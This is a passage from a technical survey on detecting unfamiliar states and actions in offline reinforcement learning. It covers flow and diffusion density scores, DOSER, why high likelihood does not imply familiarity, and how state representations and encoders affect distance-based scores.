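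In *Let Offline RL Flow*, Akimov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2022) use a flow to generate actions rather than to score them. Their policy chooses a noise vector, and the inverse flow turns it into an action. With a Gaussian base, the policy can choose vectors far from zero, which produce actions unlike any in the data. In a test on a toy dataset shaped like two interleaving half circles, more of the generated points fall outside the half circles as the researchers scale up the noise vectors. They therefore replace the Gaussian with a uniform distribution between −1 and 1, which prevents the policy from choosing extreme vectors.

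On HalfCheetah, the Gaussian version did much worse, even though both flows fitted the logged actions almost equally well. Likelihood on held-out data therefore did not show which model was safer for a policy to optimize through. Over nine locomotion datasets, the uniform version averaged 81.9, compared with 57.8 for PLAS, which has the same design but uses a VAE. Much of the gap comes from two datasets on which PLAS scored about 3. On the other seven, the uniform version averaged 80.9 and PLAS averaged 73.4.

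Flow Actor-Critic, from Chae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, uses a continuous flow to penalize the value function. The penalty on an action from the policy is proportional to

w(s, a) = max(0, 1 − p̂(a|s)/ε).

The weight is zero when the density is at least ε, and it rises steadily to one as the density falls to zero. For datasets that cover many states but few different actions in each, ε is the lowest density of any logged pair, so one unusual pair can weaken the whole penalty. For datasets that cover few states but many different actions in each, the method recomputes ε from each training batch.

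Chae and colleagues chose a flow after comparing several models on two-dimensional data with four separate clusters. A single Gaussian peaked in the middle, where the true density is almost zero. A VAE covered all four clusters but also generated many points outside them. A diffusion model with 50 steps generated good samples, but its density estimate barely separated the clusters. Only the flow, evaluated in ten steps, did well at both sampling and density estimation. However, the diffusion model's density estimate was a lower bound, so the comparison doesn't show that diffusion models fit the data worse.

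### How a diffusion model gives a score

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a network receives a logged state x with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and learns to recover x. Training covers a schedule of noise levels σ₀ < σ₁ < … < σ_N, from barely visible noise to noise that hides the state completely. To generate a new state, the model starts from pure noise and removes it gradually.

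One score is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, built from the denoising errors at every level:

log p(x) ≥ C − ½ Σₜ (1/σ²ₜ₋₁ − 1/σ²ₜ) · E‖x − x̂ₜ‖²

Here x̂ₜ is the network's reconstruction from noise level σₜ, E is the average over random noise, and C collects terms that hardly depend on x. High values mean that the state is familiar. The network must run at least once per noise level, and several times per level for a stable average. One can also convert a diffusion model into a continuous flow and compute its density directly, but this again requires the divergence.

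A cheaper score is the denoising error ‖x − x̂‖ at a single noise level, where a high value means unfamiliar. It takes one pass through the network. The toy dataset shows what this error measures. For a finite log, the denoiser with the lowest training error returns the same weighted average of the logged states that appears in the gradient of the smoothed distance. If the input happens to get no noise, the errors are:

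| State | Denoising error, σ = 0.1 | Denoising error, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (in the cluster) | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| 1.0 (in the gap) | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 2.1 (beside the lone point) | 0.10 | 0.79 |

At σ = 0.1, the error is close to the distance to the nearest logged states, and 1.0 is the least familiar of the three. At σ = 1, the lone point has little influence, and 2.1 is the least familiar. The noise level therefore acts like a kernel's bandwidth.

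Adding noise before denoising also prevents the error from being zero midway between two logged states. At 1.15, halfway between 0.3 and 2.0, the weighted average for σ = 0.1 is 1.15 itself. A small random push in either direction moves the average close to the logged state on that side and raises the error to about 0.85. A trained network only approximates this ideal denoiser. It generalizes between logged states, which can help it recognize ordinary new states but can also lower the error in the gaps between them.

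### DOSER

*Beyond Penalization* introduces DOSER, which uses denoising errors to treat unfamiliar actions differently depending on where they lead. Its two diffusion models, one for actions and one for states, are small networks with four layers. For an action a in state s, the score is

E_a(s, a) = ‖a − â‖,

where â is the action that the action model recovers after adding noise. The state score E_s(s) has the same form and uses the state model. DOSER draws the noise level at random from the training schedule, which ranges from 0.02 to 80. One draw can therefore act like a narrow kernel and the next like a very wide one, so a single state gets different scores at different times. *Beyond Penalization* recommends using several noise levels for this reason.

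An action counts as unfamiliar if its error exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on the logged data. Most offline methods would then penalize it. DOSER first predicts its consequences, in these steps:

1. A learned dynamics model predicts the next state after the unfamiliar action.
2. The action model generates ten familiar actions for the same state, and DOSER picks the one with the highest estimated value.
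3. The dynamics model predicts the next state after that familiar action too.
4. The unfamiliar action is beneficial if its next state is familiar according to E_s and has at least as high a value as the other next state. Otherwise it is detrimental.

Training pulls the value of a detrimental action towards the lowest possible return, which is −366 for HalfCheetah. For a beneficial action, it pulls the value towards

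0.9 · (Q(s, a*) + V(s′) − V(s*)),

where a* is the best familiar action, V is the estimated value of a state, and s′ and s* are the next states after the unfamiliar and the familiar action. So a robot may try an unrecorded movement if it ends in a posture that the data cover and that promises at least as much reward. The rule compares only the next states and ignores the immediate rewards of the two actions. It could therefore favour a movement that reaches a slightly better posture at a high cost in energy.

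DOSER averaged 93.2 over nine D4RL locomotion datasets. The best competing method, A2PR, which uses a VAE, averaged 93.0, and the next best diffusion method averaged 88.7. DOSER's clearest gain was on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, where it scored 63.0 and the next best method scored 56.6. On Walker2d's medium data, it scored 86.7, below the 92.4 of SVR, which also uses a VAE. On two tasks with a simulated hand and a pen, DOSER averaged 83.6 and the next best method averaged 72.7, though DOSER's scores varied a lot between the four training runs.

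With data from random policies, DOSER scored 32.8 on HalfCheetah and 31.2 on Hopper, where the best alternatives scored 28.8 and 20.4. It scored only 3.5 on Walker2d, where an older method scored 12.8.

Most of DOSER's performance does not depend on scoring states. A version with no state model, which penalized every unfamiliar action, averaged 91.6 on the nine locomotion datasets. Penalizing only the detrimental actions raised the average to 92.1, although scores fell on three datasets, and adding the bonus for beneficial actions raised it to 93.2. The full method's largest gain was 4.2 points, on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data.

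Sorting the actions by their predicted outcomes also requires a dynamics model that is accurate for actions missing from the log. Performance fell when the researchers used a dynamics model from early in its training. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, it could fall below the performance of the version that penalizes all these actions without sorting them.

As a safeguard, they tried rejecting predictions on which five dynamics models disagreed. This removed fewer than 5% of the actions and made no noticeable difference. They take this as a sign that the dynamics model generalizes well, but the five models could also be making the same mistakes.

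The researchers also checked whether the beneficial actions were better than the detrimental ones, and found that the value function rated them higher. This check is partly circular, because training had pushed the values of the two groups in opposite directions.

Scoring an action or state takes a single pass, but generating the ten familiar actions requires running the diffusion model through many denoising steps. Each experiment took about 30 hours. *Beyond Penalization* lists the amount of computation as a limitation, along with the dependence on the two kinds of model.

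The paper argues for using denoising error instead of likelihoods because flows and VAEs sometimes assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones. But it also presents evidence that the two scores are closely related. On 10,000 points spread evenly over a mixture of four Gaussians, the correlation between the denoising error and the true negative log-likelihood was 0.97. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, where the true density is unknown, the correlation with a VAE's estimate was 0.78.

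When points are spread evenly, many lie far from every cluster, so a high correlation is easy to achieve and is weak evidence about the gaps between clusters. A close relation between denoising error and likelihood is still expected, because the likelihood bound is a weighted sum of squared denoising errors. To the extent that the error follows the likelihood, it should have the same flaws.

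## Why a high likelihood does not show that a state is familiar

All the density scores so far rely on the assumption that a model fitted to the log gives familiar states higher densities than unfamiliar ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this assumption can fail badly for photographs. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow for images, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They then computed the likelihoods of images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers not used in training.

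Image researchers usually report likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower number means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the log-likelihood of the unfamiliar house numbers was higher on average by about 3,300 bits, or 2,300 nats, per image.

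The same thing happened with a variational autoencoder and with PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time. It also happened when the researchers trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. But with the original datasets swapped, a flow trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood. Images of one constant colour had the highest likelihood of all under the CIFAR-10 model, at 0.589 bits per dimension. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows made almost no difference.

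Diffusion models have the same problem. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, trained a flow and a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 and tested whether likelihood could separate CIFAR-10 photographs from images of house numbers. The ROC AUC was 0.063 for the flow and 0.064 for the diffusion model, so a random CIFAR-10 photograph had a higher likelihood than a random house number only about 6% of the time. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) uses denoising errors partly to avoid this failure.

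### The same failure with a perfect model

This failure requires neither images nor a neural network. Suppose a robot's state has 17 independent coordinates, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the log. Suppose also that the logged states really follow a standard Gaussian, so a Gaussian model fits them exactly. The log density of one coordinate is

log p(x) = −½ log(2π) − ½x² ≈ −0.92 − ½x².

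Across the logged states, x² averages 1, so the log density averages −1.42 nats per coordinate. For states whose coordinates all stay close to 0, with a variance of 0.01, it averages −0.92 nats per coordinate. The gap is about 0.5 nats per coordinate, or 8.4 nats for the whole state, which corresponds to a density about 4,500 times as high.

The joint speeds of a running robot average roughly zero because its legs swing back and forth. In a state near the mean, the robot therefore has an average posture and its joints are barely moving. The model assigns such a state a higher likelihood than almost every state in the log, even though fewer than one in 100 trillion draws from the model would be this close to the mean.

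A distance score does not solve the problem. The motionless robot at the mean is typically closer to a random logged state than two random logged states are to each other. The first distance is typically √17 ≈ 4.1 and the second √34 ≈ 5.8. The policy may even handle the motionless state well, since there are logged states on every side of it. But if the robot never stops its joints in mid-stride, the logs contain no action for that situation.

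Filling in missing data can have a similar effect. Researchers often replace a missing blood test result with the average value. Under the same Gaussian model, each filled-in value raises the log density by half a nat on average, so the patients with the fewest measurements look the most familiar.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the image result with much the same arithmetic. If two datasets have the same mean, the difference between their average log-likelihoods is approximately

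½ · (curvature of the log density) · (difference in variance),

summed over the coordinates. In the robot example, the curvature is −1 and the difference in variance is 0.01 − 1, which gives the half nat per coordinate. The pixels of SVHN have nearly the same means as those of CIFAR-10 but smaller variances in all three colour channels. When the researchers pulled the pixel values of either dataset towards mid-grey, its likelihood rose, as the formula predicts.

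The derivation covers only a simplified version of Glow in which the volume term is the same for every image. In the ordinary version, the house numbers had slightly less probable noise vectors than the photographs, and their higher likelihood came from the volume term. A score such as logpZO, which leaves out the volume term, would therefore avoid the reversal here but separate the two datasets only weakly.

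### Typical sets and entropy

Probability is density multiplied by volume. In 17 dimensions, the volume within a distance r of the mean grows as r¹⁷, so there is hardly any volume near the mean. Most states drawn from the Gaussian lie about 4.1 from the mean, while the motionless robot is only about 0.4 away.

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), the researchers suggest that the image result has the same cause. They define the typical set as the inputs that satisfy

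|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε,

where H is the entropy, the average of −log p(x) over the model's own samples, and ε is a small tolerance. An input can fall outside this set because its likelihood is too high as well as because it is too low. A constant-colour image is an example, since the model gives it a very high likelihood but does not generate such images.

Entropy also helps explain why the failure goes in only one direction. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from a standard identity. If the test inputs follow a distribution Q and the model is P, the average log-likelihood of the inputs is

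−KL(Q ‖ P) − H(Q).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q ‖ P) measures how far Q is from the model, which is what a familiarity score should reflect. But the average also depends on the entropy of the test inputs themselves. These are the two terms in the robot example, in nats for all 17 coordinates:

| States | Divergence from the model | Entropy | Average log density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged states | 0 | 24.1 | −24.1 |
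| Nearly motionless robot | 30.7 | −15.0 | −15.7 |

The divergence correctly shows that the motionless states are unlike the log, but their entropy is 39.1 nats lower, which more than cancels the 30.7 nats of divergence. The entropy of a continuous distribution has no lower limit as the states become more alike. When a model trained on varied data is tested on more uniform data, the entropy term raises the likelihood, while in the reverse case both terms lower it.

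### What image models learn

Images that compress easily tend to have a high likelihood. *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) measured the compressed file size of images from 12 datasets. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was below −0.9, so sorting the images by file size, smallest first, would have given nearly the same ranking as sorting them by likelihood, highest first.

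They also changed complexity directly by averaging the pixels of random-noise images over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour. The likelihood rose at every step, although none of the images looked like those in CIFAR-10.

*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) shows how a flow built from coupling layers produces this result. Each layer uses some of the pixels to predict how to shift and rescale the others. If the predicted shift nearly cancels a pixel's value, the layer can multiply the remainder by a large factor, which raises the volume term, without producing an improbable noise vector. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other in almost any picture, so a flow trained on images of clothing can also predict the pixels of a handwritten digit. Large areas of one colour are the easiest to predict.

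To test this explanation, the researchers narrowed the networks inside the coupling layers so that they could pass on less detail. In the model trained on clothing, the likelihood of digits fell below that of clothing, which stayed about the same. In the model trained on photographs of faces, the change helped, but house numbers still had a slightly higher likelihood than faces. PixelCNN, VAEs and diffusion models have no coupling layers, so this mechanism can't be the whole explanation, though predictable neighbouring pixels could also raise the likelihoods those models assign.

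### Whether the model is wrong

If the CIFAR-10 distribution can never produce a house number, the true density of house numbers under it is zero, and any high value a model assigns them is an error. According to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues (2021), a different group from those behind DARL and CPED, attribute the high values to poor model fit for this reason. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may be part of the problem, since a perfect model of non-overlapping data would give house numbers a log-likelihood of minus infinity.

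Ordinary training does little to prevent a model from giving unfamiliar states a high likelihood. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that any bounded density can be changed to give chosen unfamiliar inputs an arbitrarily high density without changing the density of any training example. The extra probability comes from the space between training examples.

The mistake may not show up on new data either. In the toy dataset of single numbers, a spike of density 10 and width 0.001 at the gap state 1.0 would take only 1% of the total probability. If the density everywhere else fell by 1% to make room, the log-likelihood of ordinary states would drop by only 0.01 nats, which is too little to notice. Yet 1.0 would have the highest density of any state.

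Kamkari and colleagues disagree that poor fit is the main cause. They compared unfamiliar images with images generated by the model. A model's density is exact for its own samples by definition, yet the unfamiliar images still had higher likelihoods. The researchers accept that the model's density is wrong around the unfamiliar images, but they argue that a model can fit the data well overall and still be wrong in a region so small that it hardly ever generates a sample there.

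They explain that such regions can arise when groups of data differ in dimension. Consider a mixture of two groups of points in three dimensions. The main group has a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and 10⁻⁷ in the third, so it is almost a flat sheet. The other group holds a millionth of the probability and has a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 10⁻⁷ in the other two, so it is almost a line. The line's peak density is ten times the sheet's because its probability is concentrated in a far smaller volume.

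Simple images resemble the line because they vary in fewer ways than complex ones. The states of a robot with a jammed joint could resemble it too, since they vary in fewer directions than normal. But these states get a high density only if the model also places a narrow peak there. To explain why models do this for simple images, Kamkari and colleagues rely on the kind of pixel prediction that Kirichenko and colleagues found.

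### Why a perfect density is not enough

Even an exact density depends on the coordinates used to describe a state. Suppose a joint's speed x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so every speed has a density of 1. Another engineer records y = x², which is proportional to the joint's kinetic energy. Values of y bunch up near zero, and the change-of-variables formula gives them a density of 1/(2√y). A third engineer records √x. These are the exact densities of the same two speeds:

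| Speed x | Density of x | Density of x² | Density of √x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 5.00 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.56 | 1.90 |

The slow joint is nine times as "familiar" as the fast one in the second column of densities and a third as familiar in the last, though all three engineers recorded the same information. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. If the true density p is positive everywhere, one can choose nearly any positive score s and find an invertible change of coordinates that makes s the new density. In one dimension, the new coordinate is

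f(x) = ∫ p(t)/s(t) dt,

with the integral running up to x. Its slope is p/s, and dividing the old density p by this slope gives s.

If s is constant, the new density is the same everywhere, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can separate any two states. Fixing the overall distribution in advance does not help either, because in two or more dimensions Le Lan and Dinh construct a map that swaps a normal point and an outlier while leaving that distribution unchanged. An encoder whose outputs follow a perfect Gaussian can therefore still place an unfamiliar state at the Gaussian's centre, where the density is highest.

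Engineers don't choose coordinates to fool a detector, so these constructions show what is possible rather than what usually happens. Linear rescaling is harmless for an exact density because it adds the same constant to every log density, but nonlinear changes are common. For example, taking the logarithm of a blood test result multiplies its density by the result, so a value ten times as large gains 2.3 nats in log density relative to the smaller one.

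A density of exactly zero stays zero under any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse, so the argument does not apply to states that are impossible under the behaviour policy. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that this exception helps much, because even slight Gaussian noise on the data makes the density positive everywhere. Most fitted models also give every state a positive density.

### Repairs and their limits

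Typicality tests flag both unusually high and unusually low likelihoods. Nalisnick and colleagues estimate the entropy H from the training data, then choose the threshold ε so that 99% of batches drawn from held-out data pass. With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and 100% of batches of ten, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

The test is much weaker on small batches because likelihoods vary widely between inputs. Averaging over M independent inputs divides the standard deviation by √M but leaves the difference between the two datasets unchanged. In the robot example, a test of single states with 1% false alarms has a tolerance of 8.2 nats. The log-likelihood of the nearly motionless robot differs from the average by 8.4 nats, so the test barely detects it. If the coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.25 instead of 0.1, the difference is 8.0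 nats and the test misses it.

With ten independent states, the tolerance falls to 2.4 nats and the test detects both. But a robot's consecutive states are far from independent, so ten readings in a row provide much less evidence than ten separate images. Waiting for a batch also delays any recovery.

Larger batches don't help when unfamiliar inputs have the same typical likelihood as familiar ones. A flow trained on faces gave CIFAR-10 images nearly the same distribution of likelihoods as the faces, so the test could not reliably reject the CIFAR-10 images, even in batches of 200.

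Likelihood ratios compare the model with a second, background model. The score is log p(x) − log r(x), where p is the model's density and r is the background density. A high score means that x is familiar. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that the entropy of the test inputs also cancels when the score is averaged over them. But the background model is effectively a guess about what unfamiliar inputs look like.

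In the robot example, a poorly chosen background model can still give the motionless robot too high a score. One way to build a background model is to train it on randomly perturbed data, which for robot states would give a wider distribution than the log. If the background is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2, the motionless robot still scores 6.3 nats higher than the average logged state. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it correctly scores 25.2 nats lower, but choosing that background requires knowing that the unfamiliar states are near the mean.

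The correction from Serrà and colleagues uses a file compressor as the background model. Their score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

where L(x) is the compressed size in bits, both terms are per dimension, and a high value means unfamiliar. A simple image has a small L, which offsets its high likelihood. For a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the ROC AUC for house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950. It is harder to apply to robot states, because a list of 17 numbers is too short for a general-purpose compressor to find much structure.

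Another repair adds an estimate of local dimension. For a flow, Kamkari and colleagues count the directions in which a small change to the noise vector noticeably changes the generated image. Their method flags an input if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its dimension is low. They compared several repairs using the same trained flow, with these ROC AUCs:

| Score | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on house numbers | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on faces | Trained on house numbers, tested on CIFAR-10 | Trained on house numbers, tested on faces |
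|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Complexity correction | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 | 0.639 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.302 | 0.099 |
| Likelihood and dimension | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 | 0.996 |

The complexity correction and the likelihood ratio both do worse than the plain likelihood on the last two tests, where the plain likelihood was already nearly perfect. Earlier comparisons often left out such easy cases, so they did not show this drop in performance.

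The combined score's AUC overstates how well it would work in practice. The score has two thresholds, and the AUC uses the best pair at each false alarm rate, which requires knowing the unfamiliar data in advance. A low enough dimension threshold reduces the method to the plain likelihood, so an AUC computed this way can never be lower than the likelihood's. Still, this advantage does not easily explain the rise in AUC from 0.063 to 0.936.

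Outlier exposure instead trains the model to give low likelihoods to a set of known outliers. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of faces. It separated the two well, but house numbers still had likelihoods similar to CIFAR-10's. When they trained against house numbers instead, faces had the same problem. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) found that methods that create outliers by perturbing the training images also fail on certain unfamiliar datasets.

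A different prior can help when the data form separate groups. A flow with a single Gaussian prior must leave a thin strip of density between the groups. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2019) tested points in this strip in two dimensions. These points had an average log-likelihood of −4.87 nats, close to the −3.25 of the real data. When the prior was a mixture of two Gaussians, one for each group, the average fell to −40.11.

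This repair requires dividing the data into groups before training, but a robot's gait is a continuous cycle with no obvious place to divide it. On images, Kamoi and Kobayashi used small subsets because the full datasets would have needed many groups. They also found that models trained on a single kind of clothing still gave digits high likelihoods, so the mismatch between one Gaussian and several groups can't be the only cause.

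### From images to robot states

The causes of this problem do not all apply equally to a robot whose state has a dozen or so coordinates. The flow's tendency to predict pixels from their neighbours matters less, because joint angles have no such uniform local pattern. It still matters for robots that use camera images, unless an encoder first turns the images into more meaningful features.

The low-variance effect does carry over, but it gets weaker as the number of dimensions falls. Under the Gaussian model with d independent coordinates, a set of states with variance v has an average log density ½d(1 − v) above that of the logged states. The log density of individual logged states has a standard deviation of √(d/2). The gap in standard deviations is therefore

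(1 − v) · √(d/2).

Suppose familiar states follow a standard Gaussian, and unfamiliar states have the same mean but a variance of only v = 0.01 in each coordinate. The unfamiliar states then have a higher average log-likelihood under that Gaussian than the familiar ones. Measured in standard deviations of the familiar states' log-likelihood, the gap is about 39 for an image with 3,072 values, 2.9 for 17 coordinates and 1.0 for two. On a real robot, the gap is probably smaller than 2.9, because coordinates that move together reduce the effective number of dimensions. The effect also requires unfamiliar states to stay close to the mean. Many faults add variance instead, which lowers the likelihood as it should.

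Likelihoods distinguished familiar from unfamiliar data better in tables of measurements than in images. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on two physics datasets, HEPMASS with 15 measurements per event and MINIBOONE with 50. In each test, they trained on one of two classes of particle event and treated the other as unfamiliar. The ROC AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, so a familiar event usually had a higher likelihood than an unfamiliar one, but the two classes overlapped considerably. Kernel density estimates did about as well on the simulated lunar lander in *OOD-RL-Bench*.

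Flows can still overestimate likelihoods on simple data. The master's thesis *A Step Towards Understanding Normalizing Flows and their Likelihood Behavior* (de Bruin, 2024) uses training data from Gaussians with correlated coordinates, so the true density of every test point is known. The flow's likelihoods stayed close to the true values when the test data were only shrunk towards the mean, but were far too high when the test data were shifted by 0.25.

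Detection was worse when de Bruin combined the two changes, shrinking 20-dimensional test data to 0.75 of their original spread and shifting them by 0.25. The flow's likelihoods for these states overlapped completely with those for the training data, so no threshold could separate them. Shrinking the data raised their likelihood, as it should, but the flow underestimated how much the shift should lower it. The low-variance effect and estimation error can therefore both matter when the data have about as many dimensions as a robot's state.

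The low-variance effect also matters for methods that use density as an objective. Under the 17-dimensional Gaussian model, the log density at the mean is 8.5 nats above the average over the logged states, so rewarding density without limit pulls the agent towards a state that almost never occurs. CORMPO's bonus has this problem, but the thresholds in DASP and in the method of Tumay and colleagues avoid much of it. Those two methods still classify the motionless robot as familiar, but they give the policy no incentive to reach that state.

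## How the state representation changes the answer

Even an exact density depends on the coordinates that describe a state. Distances and kernel estimates are more sensitive to this choice, because just changing the units can reverse which of two states appears more familiar.

### Units and scaling

Suppose two new states have the same nearest logged state, which has a position of 0 m and a joint speed of 0 rad/s. The first new state differs from it only in position, by 0.5 m, and the second differs only in joint speed, which is 5 rad/s. Across the log, the standard deviation is 0.1 m for position and 5 rad/s for joint speed.

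| New state | Distance in raw numbers | Distance in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5 m, 0 rad/s) | 0.5 | 5 |
| (0 m, 5 rad/s) | 5 | 1 |

In raw units, the displaced state is ten times closer than the fast one, but dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation reverses the order. The raw distance adds metres to radians per second, so it has no physical meaning. Recording the position in millimetres would raise the displaced state's distance from 0.5 to 500 for the same robot state.

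Dividing by the standard deviation removes the units but assumes that one standard deviation matters equally in every coordinate. If a joint barely moved in the log and has a standard deviation of 0.001 rad, a change of 0.01 rad counts as ten standard deviations. Such a large distance is sensible if the joint was locked, but not if the change is sensor noise. Other weights are possible. For example, PRDC's β sets how much a difference in state counts relative to a difference in action.

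Scaling each coordinate separately also misses relations between them. Take the robot whose two joint angles always move together, apart from a little noise. The common posture (0.5, 0.5) and the impossible-looking (0.5, −0.5) are equally far from the mean, at 0.71. The Mahalanobis distance corrects this by using the covariance matrix Σ of the data:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where μ is the mean. It measures each direction in that direction's own standard deviations, which gives 0.5 for the common posture and 7.1 for the other. No linear change of units affects it. But it describes the whole log as one Gaussian, so it can't detect a gap between two groups of states.

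### Distance in space and distance in steps

Rescaling the coordinates cannot correct the distance between two positions on opposite sides of a wall. If they are 0.2 m apart and the nearest door is 5 m away, a robot that moves 0.1 m per step needs about 100 steps to get from one to the other, but only 30 to reach a point 3 m away in its own room. Stretching the axis that crosses the wall by a factor of 100 would separate the two positions, but it would separate neighbouring positions inside each room just as much.

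If the log covers only one side of a wall, states just across the wall still count as familiar under a nearest-neighbour score, even though the actions recorded on the logged side may be useless there.

Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, learn a distance that takes the dynamics into account. Their method, GELATO, trains a variational autoencoder that encodes a state and action as a code z and decodes z into a prediction of the next state, with a mean μ and a spread σ. The distance between two codes is the length of the shortest path between them, where a stretch of path is long if the prediction changes a lot along it. In the simplest version, the length of a path is

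∫ √(‖dμ/dt‖² + ‖dσ/dt‖²) dt,

with t running from one end to the other. The full version averages over several decoders and models random noise in the environment separately.

The researchers first tried this on a 15 × 15 grid divided into four rooms, with 10,000 random moves as data. Raw coordinates put cells on opposite sides of a wall close together. The straight-line distance between codes separated the rooms, but it put the other three rooms at similar distances. The shortest-path distance correctly put the room behind two narrow passages farthest away. The predicted spread probably accounts for much of this result, because a path straight through a wall changes the predicted position very little.

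They then compared the shortest-path and straight-line distances on D4RL tasks with three simulated robots, keeping the rest of the method unchanged. The penalty on the reward was the average distance from a state-action pair to its five nearest neighbours in the log. The shortest-path distance gave a higher return on eight of nine datasets. On Walker2d's medium data, the return was 1,269 with the shortest path and 312 with the straight line. The exception was Hopper's medium-expert data, where the return was 574 with the shortest path and 815 with the straight line.

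The method was competitive only with the shortest-path distance, beating MOPO, which uses an ensemble, on seven of the nine datasets, compared with one for the straight-line distance. The shortest path also clearly outperformed the straight line in simulated driving with five recorded episodes per task.

These gains may not come from geometry alone, because the shortest-path distance includes the predicted spread and the straight-line distance does not. Tennenholtz and Mannor also report that plots of the D4RL data looked similar under both distances, which is hard to reconcile with a difference as large as the one on Walker2d. The method took about five times as long as using the decoder's variance, mainly because it searches for a shortest path to compute each distance.

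Even this distance is the same in both directions, whereas the number of time steps between two states often depends on the direction. A walking robot can fall within a few time steps and may never get up. A recovery controller needs the number of steps from the unfamiliar state back to the data.

### What an encoder can lose or add

The encoders that most methods use for camera images can make unfamiliar states look familiar, or familiar states look new.

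In the first fault, *feature collapse*, the encoder maps some unfamiliar inputs to the same region as familiar ones (*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, 2023). For example, an encoder trained for a robot that picks up cups may produce the same code whether or not a person's hand is beside the cup. Any score computed from that code will then be the same for both scenes, however accurate the density estimate is. This is harmless if the robot should act the same way in both scenes, but dangerous if it should stop when the hand is there.

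*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) suggests that feature collapse is one reason distances and densities computed from a network's features had measured uncertainty less well than ensembles.

A code can also have the opposite fault and change sharply with irrelevant detail such as lighting, as raw pixels do. A colour image of 128 × 128 pixels contains 49,152 values. If slightly brighter light raises each value by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the new image is a Euclidean distance of 11.1 from the original. If a small object of 10 × 10 pixels disappears and each of its values changes by 0.5, the distance is 8.7. By pixel distance, the brighter room is therefore less familiar than the room with the object missing.

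A common remedy for both faults is to limit how much the encoder f can shrink or stretch distances:

K_L · ‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K_U · ‖x − y‖.

The lower limit keeps different states from collapsing together, and the upper limit keeps small changes in the state from causing large changes in its representation. A network can meet both limits if it is built from layers of the form x + g(x), where g's output changes by at most L times as much as its input and L is below 1. Each layer then multiplies any distance by a factor between 1 − L and 1 + L. Spectral normalization, which rescales a layer's weights, keeps L below the chosen value. The guarantee weakens with depth. With L = 0.5, ten layers can still shrink distances by a factor of about 1,000.

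Many image networks use downsampling layers, which reduce an image's resolution. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) proves that these networks don't guarantee even this lower limit. The layers discard some values, so inputs that differ only in those values get identical codes. The paper concludes that the good results of such networks need another explanation.

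The remedy also requires choosing which distance between inputs to preserve. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that this choice is difficult for high-dimensional data and that spectral normalization corresponds to Euclidean distance. For images, brightening a room produces a larger Euclidean distance than removing an object from it, so an encoder that preserved this distance perfectly would still make the brighter room seem less familiar than the room with the missing object.

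### A code in which actions are translations

Reichlin and colleagues avoid the problem of choosing an image distance by building the code around the robot's actions. Their robot moves its gripper without rotating it, so an action a is a displacement in three dimensions. They train an encoder E on camera images so that taking an action adds that action to the code:

E(s′) = E(s) + a.

Minimizing ‖E(s′) − E(s) − a‖² over recorded steps trains the encoder E to make the change in code between consecutive states match the action a, which is a form of equivariance. An extra term puts the robot's starting position at the origin. The resulting code is the gripper's position in space, to scale, although the encoder receives only images.

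The encoder learned from six recordings, 1,741 steps in total, in which the arm moved throughout its workspace and touched the object it would later pick up. Touching the object matters because the encoder's output should follow the gripper and stay the same when only the object moves.

A second network estimates how densely the demonstrations cover a code z. It is a mixture density network, which outputs the means, variances and weights of several Gaussians:

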